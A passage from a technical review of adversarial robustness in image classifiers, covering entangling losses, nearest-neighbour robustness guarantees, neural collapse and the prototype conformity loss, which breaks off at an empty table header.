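Averages over each block show a similar pattern across the whole network, with entanglement roughly constant or rising in the first three blocks and falling steadily in the last. The last block's average agrees with the measurements of its individual layers only if the fall in its output layer outweighs the rise in its other layers.

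The pattern didn't appear on MNIST. In a small network with one convolutional and three fully connected layers, the loss fell in every layer throughout training. Frosst and colleagues suggest that MNIST digits are easier to separate because images of the same digit already resemble each other pixel by pixel. This is plausible, but the natural tendency they wanted to encourage was absent on the dataset where the reward helped most.

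### Accuracy on clean images

For MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing in ten classes, Frosst and colleagues used a network with two convolutional and three fully connected layers. For CIFAR-10 they used a 15-layer ResNet. The average accuracies on test images were:

| Dataset | Cross-entropy only | With the entangling reward | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.82% | 99.16% | 4 |
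| Fashion-MNIST | 90.25% | 91.06% | 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 89.71% | 89.90% | 100 |

The reward removed about 29% of the errors on MNIST, 8% on Fashion-MNIST and 2% on CIFAR-10. On the first two, the average entangled network beat the best ordinary one, so the gains are probably not due to chance, despite the small number of runs. The CIFAR-10 gain was only 0.19 points, or about 19 images in a test set of 10,000. The best run there was 1.1 to 1.3 points above the average, which suggests a standard deviation of around half a point between runs. Averaged over 100 runs, a gain of 0.19 points is probably real, but it has little practical value.

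The paper also reports results for SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, but the averages (89.90% and 89.71%) can't be right because they exceed the best runs (88.81% and 87.63%). They are identical to the CIFAR-10 averages, so someone probably copied those into the wrong row. The table above therefore omits SVHN.

SVHN does provide some evidence that the reward acts as a regulariser, a constraint that stops a network from fitting chance patterns in its training data. When Frosst and colleagues trained for long enough to overfit, the entangled network began overfitting about 5,000 steps later than the ordinary one, and overfitted much less. They had left out dropout and other regularisers to isolate the effect, so the gains may shrink in a network that already uses them. The abstract in the conference proceedings describes the benefit as "marginally improved generalization", which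 seems fair.

An automated search also chose the sign of $\alpha$, so training could either reward or penalise entanglement. Over 64 training runs of the CIFAR-10 ResNet, the search settled on large negative values, which strongly reward entanglement. But it also tuned the learning rate and starting temperature, and such a search concentrates its runs where earlier ones did well, so it didn't test positive values as thoroughly. The result shows that good settings exist with a strong reward, but it is weaker evidence that separating the classes in the hidden layers does harm.

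### Other uses of the reward

Two other applications give some idea of what rewarding a high loss does to features. One, in the same paper, is training image generators. A generative adversarial network trains a generator against a second network that tries to distinguish synthetic images from real ones. Frosst and colleagues replaced the second network with the soft nearest-neighbour loss, computed on raw pixels with "real" and "synthetic" as the two classes, and trained the generator to maximise it.

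On MNIST this produced realistic digits of every class, including twos with and without a loop, but they were smoother than those of an ordinary generator. Frosst and colleagues think this is probably because a synthetic image can score well by lying halfway between two real ones. The method failed on CIFAR-10, where the pixel distance between images is a poor guide to what they show. If hidden layers respond the same way, part of the higher loss may come from blending images of different classes rather than from finding useful shared features.

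The second application, *Entangled Watermarks as a Defense against Model Extraction* (2020), depends directly on shared features. A model's owner can watermark it by training it to give unusual answers to a few secret inputs, then use these to recognise a stolen copy. If separate groups of neurons handle secret and ordinary inputs, a thief who trains a copy on the model's ordinary answers won't reproduce the watermark. The method therefore uses the soft nearest-neighbour loss to make the same neurons represent both. Because the method mixes watermarked data with ordinary data, it doesn't test whether mixing the original classes helps.

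*Syntriever* (2025), which trains a system for finding documents, cites Frosst and colleagues for the term "entanglement" but uses it for clustering examples of the same class closely, the opposite of what they meant.

### Entanglement in an adversarially trained network

Mixing the classes reduces the distance between them in the hidden layers, and one would expect that to make an attacker's work easier. Frosst and colleagues do not claim that entangled networks resist adversarial examples, but they do argue that the smaller distance need not be a weakness. Their evidence is a comparison of two MNIST networks of the same design, one trained on clean digits and the other on PGD examples following Mądry and colleagues. Neither had an entangling reward. They measured the soft nearest-neighbour loss in four layers on a batch of 128 test digits:

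| Layer | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 1.39 | 2.21 |
| Second convolution | 0.75 | 1.97 |
| Fully connected layer | 1.75 | 0.46 |
| Class scores (logits) | 0.13 | 0.21 |

They conclude that the robust network's convolutional layers are more entangled, and that this supports their view that entanglement is beneficial. In the main text, they summarise this more broadly, saying that robust MNIST models "have higher entanglement than non-robust counterparts". The fully connected layer contradicts that summary, because its loss fell by almost three quarters. If these numbers are taken at face value, the robust network keeps the digits mixed for longer and then separates them abruptly.

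But the numbers may not show this, because they all use a fixed temperature of 100. The loss at a fixed temperature also depends on the size of the activations, which was the reason for minimising over temperature. In a batch of 128 digits, a layer whose distances are all tiny compared with $\sqrt{100} = 10$ would score between 2.3 and 2.4, however well it separates the classes. The robust network's convolutional layers score close to this, at 2.21 and 1.97.

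A crude model gives an idea of how large a change of scale would be needed. Suppose that in a given layer all classmates are equally far from each point, and that all points of other classes are also equally far from it, though at a greater distance. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the two squared distances. With nine points of other classes for every classmate, the loss is

$$\ell = \log\left(1 + 9\, e^{-\Delta / T}\right)$$

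Dividing the features by $c$ divides $\Delta$ by $c^2$. For the first convolution, a loss of 1.39 corresponds to $\Delta \approx 109$ and a loss of 2.21 to $\Delta \approx 10$, so features 3.3 times smaller would account for the whole difference. The features would have to be 2.4 times smaller in the second convolution, 2.1 times larger in the fully connected layer, and 1.1 times smaller in the logits. Real distances vary much more than this, but the factors are modest.

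Such a change of scale can leave robustness unaffected. Most image classifiers use ReLU units, which pass positive values through unchanged and set negative ones to zero. In a plain ReLU network, dividing one layer's weights and biases by 3.3 and multiplying the next layer's weights by 3.3 leaves every output the same. The two versions have the same adversarial examples, but their losses at $T = 100$ can differ as much as those in the table.

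Adversarial training changes the scale of at least the output layer. In *Understanding the Logit Distributions of Adversarially-Trained Deep Neural Networks*, Seguin, Ndirango and colleagues (2021) compared ordinary and adversarially trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10. For most of training, the adversarially trained networks had much smaller top scores and smaller gaps between the top two. Late in training, this difference largely disappeared on the training images, though not on test images. These are output scores on another dataset, so they don't show what happened in the MNIST network's convolutional layers, but they make it unsafe to assume that the scale there stayed the same.

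### Later measurements in robust networks

Repeating the comparison with the loss minimised over temperature, or with cosine distance, would remove most of this ambiguity. The closest later work uses other measures, some of which don't depend on scale.

The most relevant paper is *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness* (2023). It divides the spread of the features within each class by the spread of the class averages, a ratio that stays the same if all the features are enlarged equally. Su, Zhang and colleagues trained a VGG network and a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, both normally and adversarially (using PGD with a limit of 8/255), and computed the ratio for each layer. It fell with depth in all the networks, but more slowly in the adversarially trained ones. So robust networks seem to keep their classes looser until later layers, in line with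 the convolutional half of the MNIST table, and differences in feature scale can't explain this.

The ratio is still an imperfect measure of mixing, because it is low only if each class forms one compact cluster, whereas the soft nearest-neighbour loss can also be low if a class forms several. Take the earlier example in one dimension, with class A at 0, 1, 20 and 21 and class B at 10, 11, 30 and 31. Its soft nearest-neighbour loss at $T = 1$ is practically zero, but its ratio is about 4. If class A instead had the four lowest positions (0, 1, 10 and 11) and class B the four highest, the ratio would be about 0.25. The slower fall could therefore mean that the classes overlap more in robust networks or that each class is split into more groups, and these would affect a vote among neighbours differently.

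Su and colleagues also found that the last hidden layer can differ greatly between robust networks. With standard adversarial training, the classes eventually collapsed into compact, evenly spaced clusters on the training images, both clean and attacked. The classes did not collapse this way with TRADES, a variant that trains on clean images and adds a penalty when the prediction for an attacked copy differs. Its spread ratio was about ten times higher, even after the network fitted its training data. Robustness apparently doesn't depend on whether the last layer is compact or loose. The clusters were generally looser on test images, more so in the robust networks than in the ordinary ones.

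Dapello, Feather and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception*, examined ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet. They estimated how many classes a linear classifier could separate per feature in each layer. This number was highest in the last layer for both ordinary and adversarially trained networks. They also perturbed each of 100 images in 50 ways, by up to 8/255, and measured how widely each image's features spread in each layer. Here the networks differed more clearly, as the spread grew with depth in the ordinary network but stayed roughly stable in the adversarially trained one. This spread explains robustness more directly than class mixing does, because an attack succeeds by moving one image's features far enough to change the label.

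Several other comparisons also find that adversarial training makes features respond less, or differently, to small changes in the input:

- *Rethinking Robust Contrastive Learning from the Adversarial Perspective* (2023) compared the features of clean and attacked images in every layer. They were very similar in adversarially trained networks and clearly different in ordinary ones.
- *Beyond Activation Alignment* (2026) constructed small image perturbations that distinguish ordinary CIFAR-10 networks from those trained with PGD, TRADES or a third robust method, MART.
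- Ismalej, Cloninger and Mishne (2026), in *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness*, trained 48 small MNIST networks and measured how far an attack moved each image in a map of the last hidden layer. They divided by the typical distance between clean images, on the grounds that raw distances are not comparable across networks. In all 45 combinations of training method, attack and perturbation size, the adversarially trained networks moved their images no farther than the ordinary ones did.

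The early layers seem important for this stability. *Identifying Layers Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks* (2021) reset the layers of a ResNet-50 to see how much each one mattered. Resetting the first layers damaged an adversarially trained network much more than an ordinary one, which suggests that adversarial training changes them substantially. This fits the large change in the convolutional layers in the MNIST comparison, but it doesn't show whether that change was in mixing, scale or sensitivity.

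*Examining the Proximity of Adversarial Examples to Class Manifolds in Deep Networks* (Pócoš, Bečková and Farkaš, 2022) uses the soft nearest-neighbour loss to measure how entangled attacked images are with clean test images in networks with ordinary training. The two groups were entangled, but gradually less so in deeper layers. This result can't confirm or refute the claim about mixed classes, because it measures how far attacked images stand apart from normal data.

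Even if adversarial training were firmly shown to mix the classes, the mixing might not be what makes a network robust. Both could result from ignoring fragile details that happen to distinguish the classes. A direct test would train networks with a range of positive and negative values of $\alpha$ and attack each one with the same strong adaptive attack. It is hard to predict whether mixing or separating the classes would help more, partly because the opposite approach has also had good results. *Geometric origin of adversarial vulnerability in deep learning* (2025) trains a fully connected network one layer at a time to make classes compact and keep them apart, and reports that this improves robustness. It aims for a preset ratio between the distances within and between classes, so a moderate degree of separation could still work better than either extreme.

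## Why well-separated classes can still be easy to fool

An attacker changes an image's pixels, and the network converts that change into a movement of the image's features. Whether this fools a neighbour vote depends on how far the features must move before their neighbours' labels change, and on how far a small change to the pixels can move them. A soft nearest-neighbour loss that separates the classes increases the distance the features must move, but nothing in the loss limits the network's sensitivity to its input. If that sensitivity grows faster than the distance, the classifier becomes easier to fool.

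### A guarantee for the nearest neighbour

For a classifier that uses only the single nearest neighbour, a short proof makes this exact. Write $f(x)$ for the features of image $x$, and let $z$ run over the stored training images. If the classifier labels $x$ correctly, the margin is

$$m(x) = \min_{z \text{ of a wrong class}} \|f(x) - f(z)\| \; - \min_{z \text{ of the right class}} \|f(x) - f(z)\|$$

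The Lipschitz constant $L$ of a function $f$ measures how sensitive its output is to changes in its input. It is the smallest number for which $\|f(x) - f(x')\| \le L \|x - x'\|$ for every pair of inputs $x$ and $x'$.

A perturbation $\delta$ moves the features by at most $L\|\delta\|$. By the triangle inequality, the distance to any stored point also changes by at most $L\|\delta\|$. In the worst case, the nearest wrong-class point gets closer by this amount while the nearest right-class point gets farther away by the same amount, so the margin shrinks by $2L\|\delta\|$. The label can't change while the margin is positive, so it is safe against every perturbation with

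$$\|\delta\| < \frac{m(x)}{2L}$$

*Defending Against Adversarial Examples with K-Nearest Neighbor* (Sitawarin and Wagner, 2019) proves this for $L = 1$, and dividing the features by $L$ gives the general case.

Suppose a separating loss doubles the margin between classes from 4 to 8 but raises $L$ from 10 to 30. The guarantee then falls from $4/20 = 0.20$ to $8/60 \approx 0.13$.

Multiplying all the features by $c$ multiplies both $m$ and $L$ by $c$, so the guarantee and the nearest neighbours stay the same. So neither a wide margin between classes nor a small Lipschitz constant is evidence of robustness on its own.

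Training can't raise the guarantee $m(x)/2L$ above half the pixel distance from $x$ to the nearest training image of another class, because the features of $x$ and of a wrong-class image $z$ are at most $L\|x - z\|$ apart. A nearest-neighbour search on raw pixels, where $L = 1$, falls short of this limit by half the distance from $x$ to the nearest image of the right class. A network could close that gap by pulling each class together without stretching other distances. Separating the classes can therefore help, provided that the network doesn't do so by becoming more sensitive to changes in its input.

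### Stretching a small but reliable difference

Training on ordinary data can make a network more sensitive to small changes in its input. Suppose images have two coordinates. The first usually differs by 4 between the classes, but it varies so much within each class that the classes partly overlap. The second differs by only 0.2, but the classes never overlap along it. A loss that rewards separation can then fall a long way if the network multiplies the second coordinate by 100.

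Suppose an image has a nearly identical neighbour in its own class, and its nearest neighbour from the other class differs from it by 4 in the first coordinate and 0.2 in the second. Before the stretch, the margin is about 4 and $L$ is 1, so the guarantee is 2.0. The stretch increases the margin to $\sqrt{4^2 + 20^2} \approx 20.4$ but also increases $L$ to 100, so the guarantee falls to 0.10. An attacker can now change the label by moving the second coordinate by about 0.1, half the gap between the two images. Relying on this small difference makes the separated features better at classifying clean images but also easier to fool.

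### Larger votes and learned distances

The proof extends to a vote among several neighbours. With 75 neighbours, the right class keeps its majority as long as its 38th-nearest point is closer than the 38th-nearest point of the other classes combined. The difference between these two distances can therefore replace $m(x)$ in the guarantee.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Provably Robust Metric Learning*, use the same count for distances learned with a linear map, as in Goldberger and colleagues' method. Such a distance has the form $d(x,z)^2 = (x-z)^\top M (x-z)$ for a matrix $M$. For one right-class point $x^+$ and one wrong-class point $x^-$, the smallest perturbation that makes $x^-$ at least as close as $x^+$ has size

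$$\frac{d(x, x^-)^2 - d(x, x^+)^2}{2\,\|M(x^+ - x^-)\|}$$

This formula again divides a margin by a sensitivity, but it is exact for this pair of points. The numerator is the margin, measured in squared distances, and the denominator is the rate at which that margin shrinks when the attacker moves the input in the most damaging direction.

With Euclidean distance, the formula gives the distance from $x$ to the plane halfway between the two points. The simpler guarantee can understate this distance. For example, if $x^+$ is 3 away from $x$, $x^-$ is 4 away, and the directions to them form a right angle, the simpler guarantee is 0.5 and the exact answer is 0.7. The two agree only when $x$ lies on the line segment between the points.

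Touza (2026), in *Evolutionary Adaptive Metric Learning*, proves a version for distances that vary from place to place, with a separate matrix $M(x)$ for each query. The nearest-neighbour label is safe whenever

$$2\kappa\|\delta\| < d_{\text{miss}}(x) - d_{\text{hit}}(x), \qquad \kappa = \sqrt{\Lambda} + \frac{\mathrm{Lip}_M\, \varrho}{\sqrt{\epsilon}}$$

$d_{\text{hit}}$ is the distance to the nearest training point of the predicted class, and $d_{\text{miss}}$ is the distance to the nearest training point of any other class. $\Lambda$ and $\epsilon$ are the upper and lower limits on the matrices' eigenvalues, $\mathrm{Lip}_M$ limits how fast the matrix changes from place to place, and $\varrho$ is the radius of a ball containing the data. If the matrix is the same everywhere, the second part of $\kappa$ disappears and $\sqrt{\Lambda}$ replaces $L$. Otherwise, the attacker gains a second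 advantage because moving the input also changes how the classifier measures distance.

This second part can make the guarantee very weak. With the settings in Touza's experiments, it is at least 1,200 on any dataset, which means dividing the margin by at least 2,400. Touza's condition for a vote among $k$ neighbours is also stricter than necessary, because it requires the set of neighbours to stay the same, even though the result can be the same after many neighbours change. Whether the set stays the same depends on the gap between the distances to the $k$th and $(k+1)$th neighbours, which is usually tiny with $k = 75$.

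### Separated features on MNIST

Sitawarin and Wagner tested the separating loss by training several small networks of the same design on MNIST, without adversarial examples. They classified test digits by a vote among 75 neighbours in the third convolutional layer. They tried both signs of the weight on the soft nearest-neighbour loss and reported only the best setting, which separated the classes. The entangling weights they tried evidently gave no better combination of robustness and accuracy.

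The table also includes raw pixels and two kinds of network trained without labels. An autoencoder learns to compress an image and reconstruct it. A variational autoencoder does the same, but encodes each image as a probability distribution instead of a single vector. The mean perturbation is the average Euclidean size of the smallest change the attack found that alters the vote.

| Features | Clean accuracy | Mean perturbation | Accuracy at limit 1 | Accuracy at limit 2 | Jacobian norm | Local intrinsic dimension |
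|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | 94.57% | 3.14 | 89.1% | 76.8% | 1 | 12.9 |
| Ordinary training | 98.70% | 2.11 | 91.0% | 50.1% | 26.2 | 8.5 |
| Separating loss | 99.40% | 1.71 | 85.6% | 26.6% | 37.8 | 7.0 |
| Autoencoder | 95.09% | 3.07 | 88.6% | 74.5% | 1.5 | 14.5 |
| Variational autoencoder | 96.80% | 2.09 | 82.0% | 48.8% | 2.1 | 9.4 |

The separating loss cut the error rate on clean digits from 1.30% to 0.60%, but reduced the mean perturbation from 2.11 to 1.71. Spread evenly over the 784 pixels, these perturbations would change each pixel by 0.075 and 0.061 respectively, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). When the networks' own outputs were used without any neighbour search, the mean perturbation under the CW attack was also smaller with the separating loss, at 1.25 compared with 1.47 for ordinary training.

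The Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives of every feature with respect to every pixel. Its spectral norm, the largest factor by which it can stretch a tiny change to the image, measures local sensitivity. Sitawarin and Wagner averaged this norm over a thousand test digits. The Lipschitz constant is the worst case over all possible inputs, so it is at least as large as the Jacobian norm at any input.

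Local intrinsic dimension measures how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance. If the number of points within radius $r$ grows like $r^D$, the dimension is $D$. Doubling the radius then gives 128 times as many points at dimension 7, and about 360 times as many at dimension 8.5. At high dimension most neighbours lie at nearly the same distance, so a small movement can change their order. Tightly clustered data tend to have a low dimension, which should make a nearest-neighbour vote more stable.

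The separated features had the lower dimension, which should have made them harder to fool, but they were also more sensitive, and sensitivity seems to have mattered more. The autoencoder's features had the highest dimension in the table, yet they were almost as hard to fool as raw pixels. With a Jacobian norm of 1.5, they also seem to preserve much of the pixels' geometry, and with it the pixels' poor accuracy on clean digits.

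This explanation is incomplete because the scale of the features affects the Jacobian norm but not which neighbours are nearest. A fair comparison would divide the margin by the Jacobian norm, but Sitawarin and Wagner measured only the norm. If the mean perturbation were proportional to that ratio, the table would imply that the separating loss raised the typical margin by about 17% and sensitivity by 44%. Scale might also explain why the variational autoencoder had a low Jacobian norm but unremarkable robustness.

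The autoencoder's advantage also depends on the size of the attack. At a limit of 1, the ordinary features gave the most accurate vote, at 91.0%. The autoencoder was far ahead only at larger limits. The separated features did worse than the ordinary ones at both limits in the table and at a limit of 3, where their accuracy was 5.5%, compared with 11.4% for the ordinary features.

All the perturbation sizes for the neighbour votes are upper bounds, because the 2019 attack was heuristic, and Sitawarin and Wagner published a stronger one in 2020. The 2019 attack moved the input's features towards a group of training images from another class, usually 100, and then searched for the smallest change that altered the vote. A tightly packed class may be an easier target for this attack because the whole group lies close together. That could explain part of the difference between 1.71 and 2.11, but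 it can't explain the CW results, because the CW attack doesn't use such a group.

For the autoencoder, Sitawarin and Wagner also ran an attack on the first hundred test digits that uses only the predicted labels. Its perturbations were no smaller than the gradient attack's, so there is no sign that misleading gradients caused the high score.

Classifying by a vote among nearest neighbours doesn't always add robustness either. On CIFAR-10, using a 20-layer ResNet with standard training, the mean perturbation that fooled the neighbour vote was 0.14, compared with 0.21 for the network's own output.

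### An exact test with linear maps

Wang and colleagues removed the uncertainty about the attack. For a single nearest neighbour and a linear map, they could compute the smallest successful perturbation exactly, by solving a series of small optimisation problems. They compared plain Euclidean distance on the inputs with several learned distances. One was Neighbourhood Components Analysis (NCA), the linear ancestor of the soft nearest-neighbour loss. Another was large margin nearest neighbour (LMNN), which keeps selected classmates close and pushes other classes out beyond a margin, much like the triplet loss. The error rates on MNIST were:

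| Distance | No attack | Limit 0.5 | Limit 1.0 | Limit 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | 3.3% | 11.2% | 27.4% | 52.1% |
| NCA | 2.5% | 14.0% | 45.2% | 83.9% |
| LMNN | 3.2% | 64.1% | 99.9% | 100% |
| Trained for robustness | 2.4% | 8.9% | 22.2% | 45.5% |

NCA made fewer errors than Euclidean distance on clean digits but many more under attack. LMNN is a more extreme case. Its clean error was almost the same as that of Euclidean distance, but it failed on nearly every digit at a limit of 1. Because these figures are exact, they show that neighbour-based training can reduce robustness even without a deep network.

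The pattern held on five of the six datasets, although on some of them the learned distances didn't improve clean accuracy either. The exception was Splice, where the error rate on clean examples was 32% with Euclidean distance and 13% with NCA. When the starting distance is that poor, a better one can improve both kinds of accuracy.

Wang and colleagues' own method, in the last row of the table, trains the matrix to increase the exact perturbation size for nearby pairs of right-class and wrong-class points, so the objective divides the margin by the sensitivity. On MNIST, this gave the lowest error rate both with and without an attack. *Towards Certified Robustness of Distance Metric Learning* (2020) similarly tries to enlarge the ball around each training point within which a perturbation can't change the label of the point's nearest neighbour.

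### Clean accuracy and the decision boundary

A theorem about classification in general helps explain how the separated features could be the most accurate on clean digits and still lose under attack. Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, consider a classifier $f$ for two classes and an attacker with Euclidean limit $r$. They compare its error rates with the lowest possible error rate on clean data. Let $\mathcal{E}_0$ be its excess error without an attack, $\mathcal{E}_r$ its excess error under the worst possible attack, and $B_r$ the probability that an input lies within $r$ of a point to which the classifier gives the other label. Then

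$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\mathcal{E}_0 + B_r\right) \le \mathcal{E}_r \le \mathcal{E}_0 + B_r$$

When two classifiers are both accurate, $\mathcal{E}_0$ is small and $B_r$ accounts for nearly all of their error under attack. A classifier that is 0.7 percentage points more accurate on clean digits will still have more error under attack if its boundary passes close to many more of them.

The two terms can also conflict. Suppose a small region belongs mostly to class B but lies inside the territory of class A. Labelling it B gains some clean accuracy but creates a new boundary, and every point near that boundary becomes vulnerable. Zhang and colleagues prove that, for some attack sizes, a classifier that learns clean data at the best possible rate can't also achieve the best rate under attack. The theorem covers two classes and MNIST has ten, so it is only an analogy for the results above.

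### A guarantee that shrinks with depth

If sensitivity is the problem, an obvious remedy is to limit it by design. Sitawarin and Wagner trained an autoencoder whose encoder has a Lipschitz constant of 1, so no layer can increase the distance between two images. The loss combined the reconstruction error with a reward for moving each image away from the closest image of another class in the bottleneck, the encoder's most compressed layer. The reward stopped at a preset distance. They then computed the guarantee $m(x)/2$ for a search with one neighbour in each layer:

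| Layer searched | Clean accuracy | Mean guarantee | Certified at 0.5 | Certified at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | 96.83% | 0.96 | 81.0% | 40.6% |
| First | 97.01% | 0.86 | 80.0% | 35.7% |
| Second | 97.23% | 0.78 | 76.5% | 26.8% |
| Third | 97.45% | 0.43 | 35.1% | 0.1% |
| Bottleneck | 97.52% | 0.39 | 26.7% | 0.01% |

The last two columns give the share of test digits for which no perturbation below the limit can change the label. As depth increased, accuracy on clean digits rose slightly, but this share fell by more than half. It was highest for raw pixels, without a network.

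Sitawarin and Wagner attribute the fall to the network's failure to preserve distances. A layer with a Lipschitz constant of 1 can shrink distances but not enlarge them, so the margin tends to shrink from layer to layer. Part of the fall may be an artefact of the calculation. If a layer halved every distance, its true Lipschitz constant would be 0.5, and doubling its output values would restore the guarantee without changing any neighbour. The fall is real only to the extent that the network shrinks distances between classes more than distances along the directions an attacker can use.

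In the first layer, the guaranteed mean perturbation of 0.86 is also only about half the 1.82 that the heuristic attack needed, and the true average lies somewhere between the two. Still, the guarantee is a lower bound that holds against any future attack, whereas the perturbation sizes for the 75-neighbour votes are only upper bounds on what an attack needs.

### Neural collapse

Ordinary training can separate the classes almost perfectly without a neighbour-based loss. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, kept training image classifiers long after the classifiers had stopped making errors on the training images. In the last hidden layer, the features of each class shrank towards their average. These class averages became equally long and equally far apart, measured from the overall average of the features.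 The network's output came to match a rule that picks the class with the nearest average. Papyan and colleagues call this neural collapse, and found it in three network designs on seven datasets.

They also concluded that collapse makes networks more robust. For each network, they attacked 100 test images with DeepFool, a heuristic search for small perturbations, and measured the size of the perturbation relative to the image. Between the first epoch with no training errors and the end of training, this measure rose by a median of 0.025 and a mean of 0.245. Since the mean is about ten times the median, a few networks must account for most of the improvement. Robustness and collapse both increased over this period, but that doesn't show that one caused the other.

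The theoretical argument for equally spaced class averages concerns the last layer, where they lead to weights that amplify noise about equally in every direction. But an attacker perturbs the pixels, and earlier layers can amplify the perturbation before it reaches the last one.

Suppose ten classes have collapsed completely and their averages have length one. The cosine between any two averages is $-1/9$, so they are $\sqrt{20/9} \approx 1.49$ apart. For a collapsed image, the nearest image of the same class is at distance zero and the nearest image of another class is at distance 1.49. The nearest-neighbour guarantee is therefore $1.49/(2L) \approx 0.75/L$, where $L$ is the Lipschitz constant of the layers below. The classes can't be separated further at this scale, so the guarantee now depends only on $L$. Guaranteeing safety against a perturbation of 0.5 would require $L$ to be below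 1.5.

Su and colleagues used PGD at 8/255 to attack ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers that had fully collapsed. The networks misclassified every attacked image, although random noise of similar size hardly disturbed the clusters. The attack moved the features close to the direction of another class's average, rather than into the empty space between clusters. Su and colleagues call this "cluster leaping".

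By contrast, in an early layer, where the classes had collapsed much less, a classifier that picked the nearest class average was still right on about 40% of the attacked images. The attack targeted the network's output, not this classifier, so an adaptive attack would probably succeed more often. The result still fits the idea behind DkNN that a perturbation grows as it passes through the layers. Together with the finding that TRADES networks are robust without collapsing, it suggests that collapse in the last layer is neither necessary nor sufficient for robustness.

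Collapse is also less common than the MNIST results might suggest. *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* (2026) points out that, in the 2020 measurements, the ratio of within-class to between-class variation was about 0.0001 on MNIST but above 1 on ImageNet. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) found no strong evidence of collapse on two image and two text datasets within the usual length of training. Since ImageNet classifiers are also easy to fool, collapse can't be the general cause of adversarial examples.

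Some recent defences still aim for a collapse-like arrangement. *3D-ANC* (2025) spaces the class centres at equal angles to protect classifiers of three-dimensional point clouds. *CCAR* (2026) replaces ordinary collapse with a block structure, in which each class's features occupy only some of the dimensions, and argues that the nearly empty regions this leaves absorb perturbations. By the margin argument, an empty region protects an image only if the attacker's change is too small to move the image's features across it.

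There is also a theoretical reason to avoid merging the different forms of a class into one. *Feature Averaging* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) studies two classes that each consist of several clusters, with $k$ clusters in total. The cluster centres are at right angles to each other and have length $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of input values. The paper proves that gradient descent on a two-layer network learns roughly one direction per class, the average of that class's cluster centres. The network then classifies clean data almost perfectly, but an attacker can counter all the clusters' contributions at once.

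A perturbation much smaller than half the distance between cluster centres can flip the label. If we ignore the noise and give each class $k/2$ clusters, an input at a cluster centre scores $d$ for its own class and 0 for the other. A perturbation of size $\varepsilon$, directed away from the sum of its own class's centres and towards the sum of the other's, lowers the first score and raises the second by $\varepsilon\sqrt{kd}/2$ each, so the label flips at $\varepsilon = \sqrt{d/k}$. Half the distance between two cluster centres is $\sqrt{d/2}$, which is larger by a factor of $\sqrt{k/2}$. With ten clusters and 3,072 input values, as in one of the paper's experiments, the label flips at about 17.5, while half the distance between centres is about 39.

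Li and colleagues also prove that training the network to recognise each cluster separately restores the larger radius, up to a constant factor. In experiments with ResNet-18, they divided the ten classes of MNIST and of CIFAR-10 into two groups of five. Networks trained on all ten labels resisted PGD better on the two-group task than networks trained only on the two group labels. This result favours losses that let a class keep several clusters, such as the soft nearest-neighbour loss, over losses that force each class into one. But finer labels alone don't guarantee robustness. Li and colleagues construct a network that recognises every cluster correctly and is as easy to fool as the averaging one.

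## Clustering and contrastive losses without adversarial training

Adversarial training is slow because each step of its inner attack takes about as much computation as an ordinary weight update. A loss that made the classes robust to attack using only clean images would need much less computation. Several papers claim to have found such a loss, but separating the classes can also make a network more sensitive to changes in its input.

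### Prototype conformity loss

Mustafa, Khan and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Defense by Restricting the Hidden Space of Deep Neural Networks*, blame adversarial examples mainly on different classes lying close together in a network's features. They give each class $c$ a trainable centre $w_c$, which they call a prototype. For an image with features $f_i$ and class $y_i$, out of $k$ classes, the prototype conformity loss is

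$$\ell_i = \|f_i - w_{y_i}\| - \frac{1}{k-1} \sum_{j \ne y_i} \Big( \|f_i - w_j\| + \|w_{y_i} - w_j\| \Big)$$

The first term pulls the image towards its own centre. The sum pushes the image away from the other centres and the centres away from each other. Training adds this loss to cross-entropy.

For CIFAR-10 they used a 110-layer ResNet and applied the loss at three depths in the later part of the network, two of them through small side branches. They trained with cross-entropy alone for 200 epochs, then with the combined loss for 300. Under PGD with a limit of 0.03, accuracy was 13.6% with the loss at only the last of the three positions, 20.7% with it at the last two and 27.2% with it at all three. Applying the loss only to the first layer gave no robustness and cut clean accuracy from 90.8% to 74.3%.

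Mustafa and colleagues also give a version of the margin guarantee from the previous section, which requires the closest images of different classes to be more than $2\lambda$ apart in feature space, where $\lambda$ is the farthest that a permitted perturbation can move an image's features. Their loss increases this margin but doesn't limit $\lambda$. The loss also has no lower bound. When an image's features lie exactly on their centre and all the centres are $D$ apart, the loss is $-2D$, so a network can keep reducing it by scaling up its features and centres, which adds no robustness.

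The results on CIFAR-10, with a limit of 0.03 (about 7.7/255), were:

| Training | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy only | 90.8% | 21.4% | 0.01% |
| Prototype loss, clean images only | 90.5% | 67.7% | 27.2% |
| Prototype loss, with FGSM examples | 91.3% | 75.8% | 42.5% |
| Prototype loss, with PGD examples | 91.9% | 74.9% | 46.7% |

The paper's headline figure, 46.7%, comes from a network that had adversarial training. Even in the paper's own comparison, the network trained on clean images scored 39.3% under PGD at a limit of 0.02, while Mądry and colleagues' method scored 48.5%. Still, going from almost zero to 27.2% without any adversarial examples would be a considerable achievement if it were real.

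### The same network under stronger attacks

Croce and Hein tested a published copy of this network with AutoAttack and measured a robust accuracy of 0.28%, down from the reported 32.32%. They don't say whether the copy had adversarial training, but it almost certainly had not. The reported 32.32% is close to the paper's results for clean training and about ten points below its weakest adversarially trained network. The code that Mustafa and colleagues released has separate scripts for adversarial training, and lists the clean-trained network at 31.10% under PGD and 89.55% on clean images. The copy that Croce and Hein tested had a similar clean accuracy of 89.16%.

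Their detailed results show where the original test went wrong. The table compares the network with an adversarially trained one from Mądry and colleagues, both at 8/255. The PGD attacks in it use 100 steps and five starting points.

| Attack | Prototype loss | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
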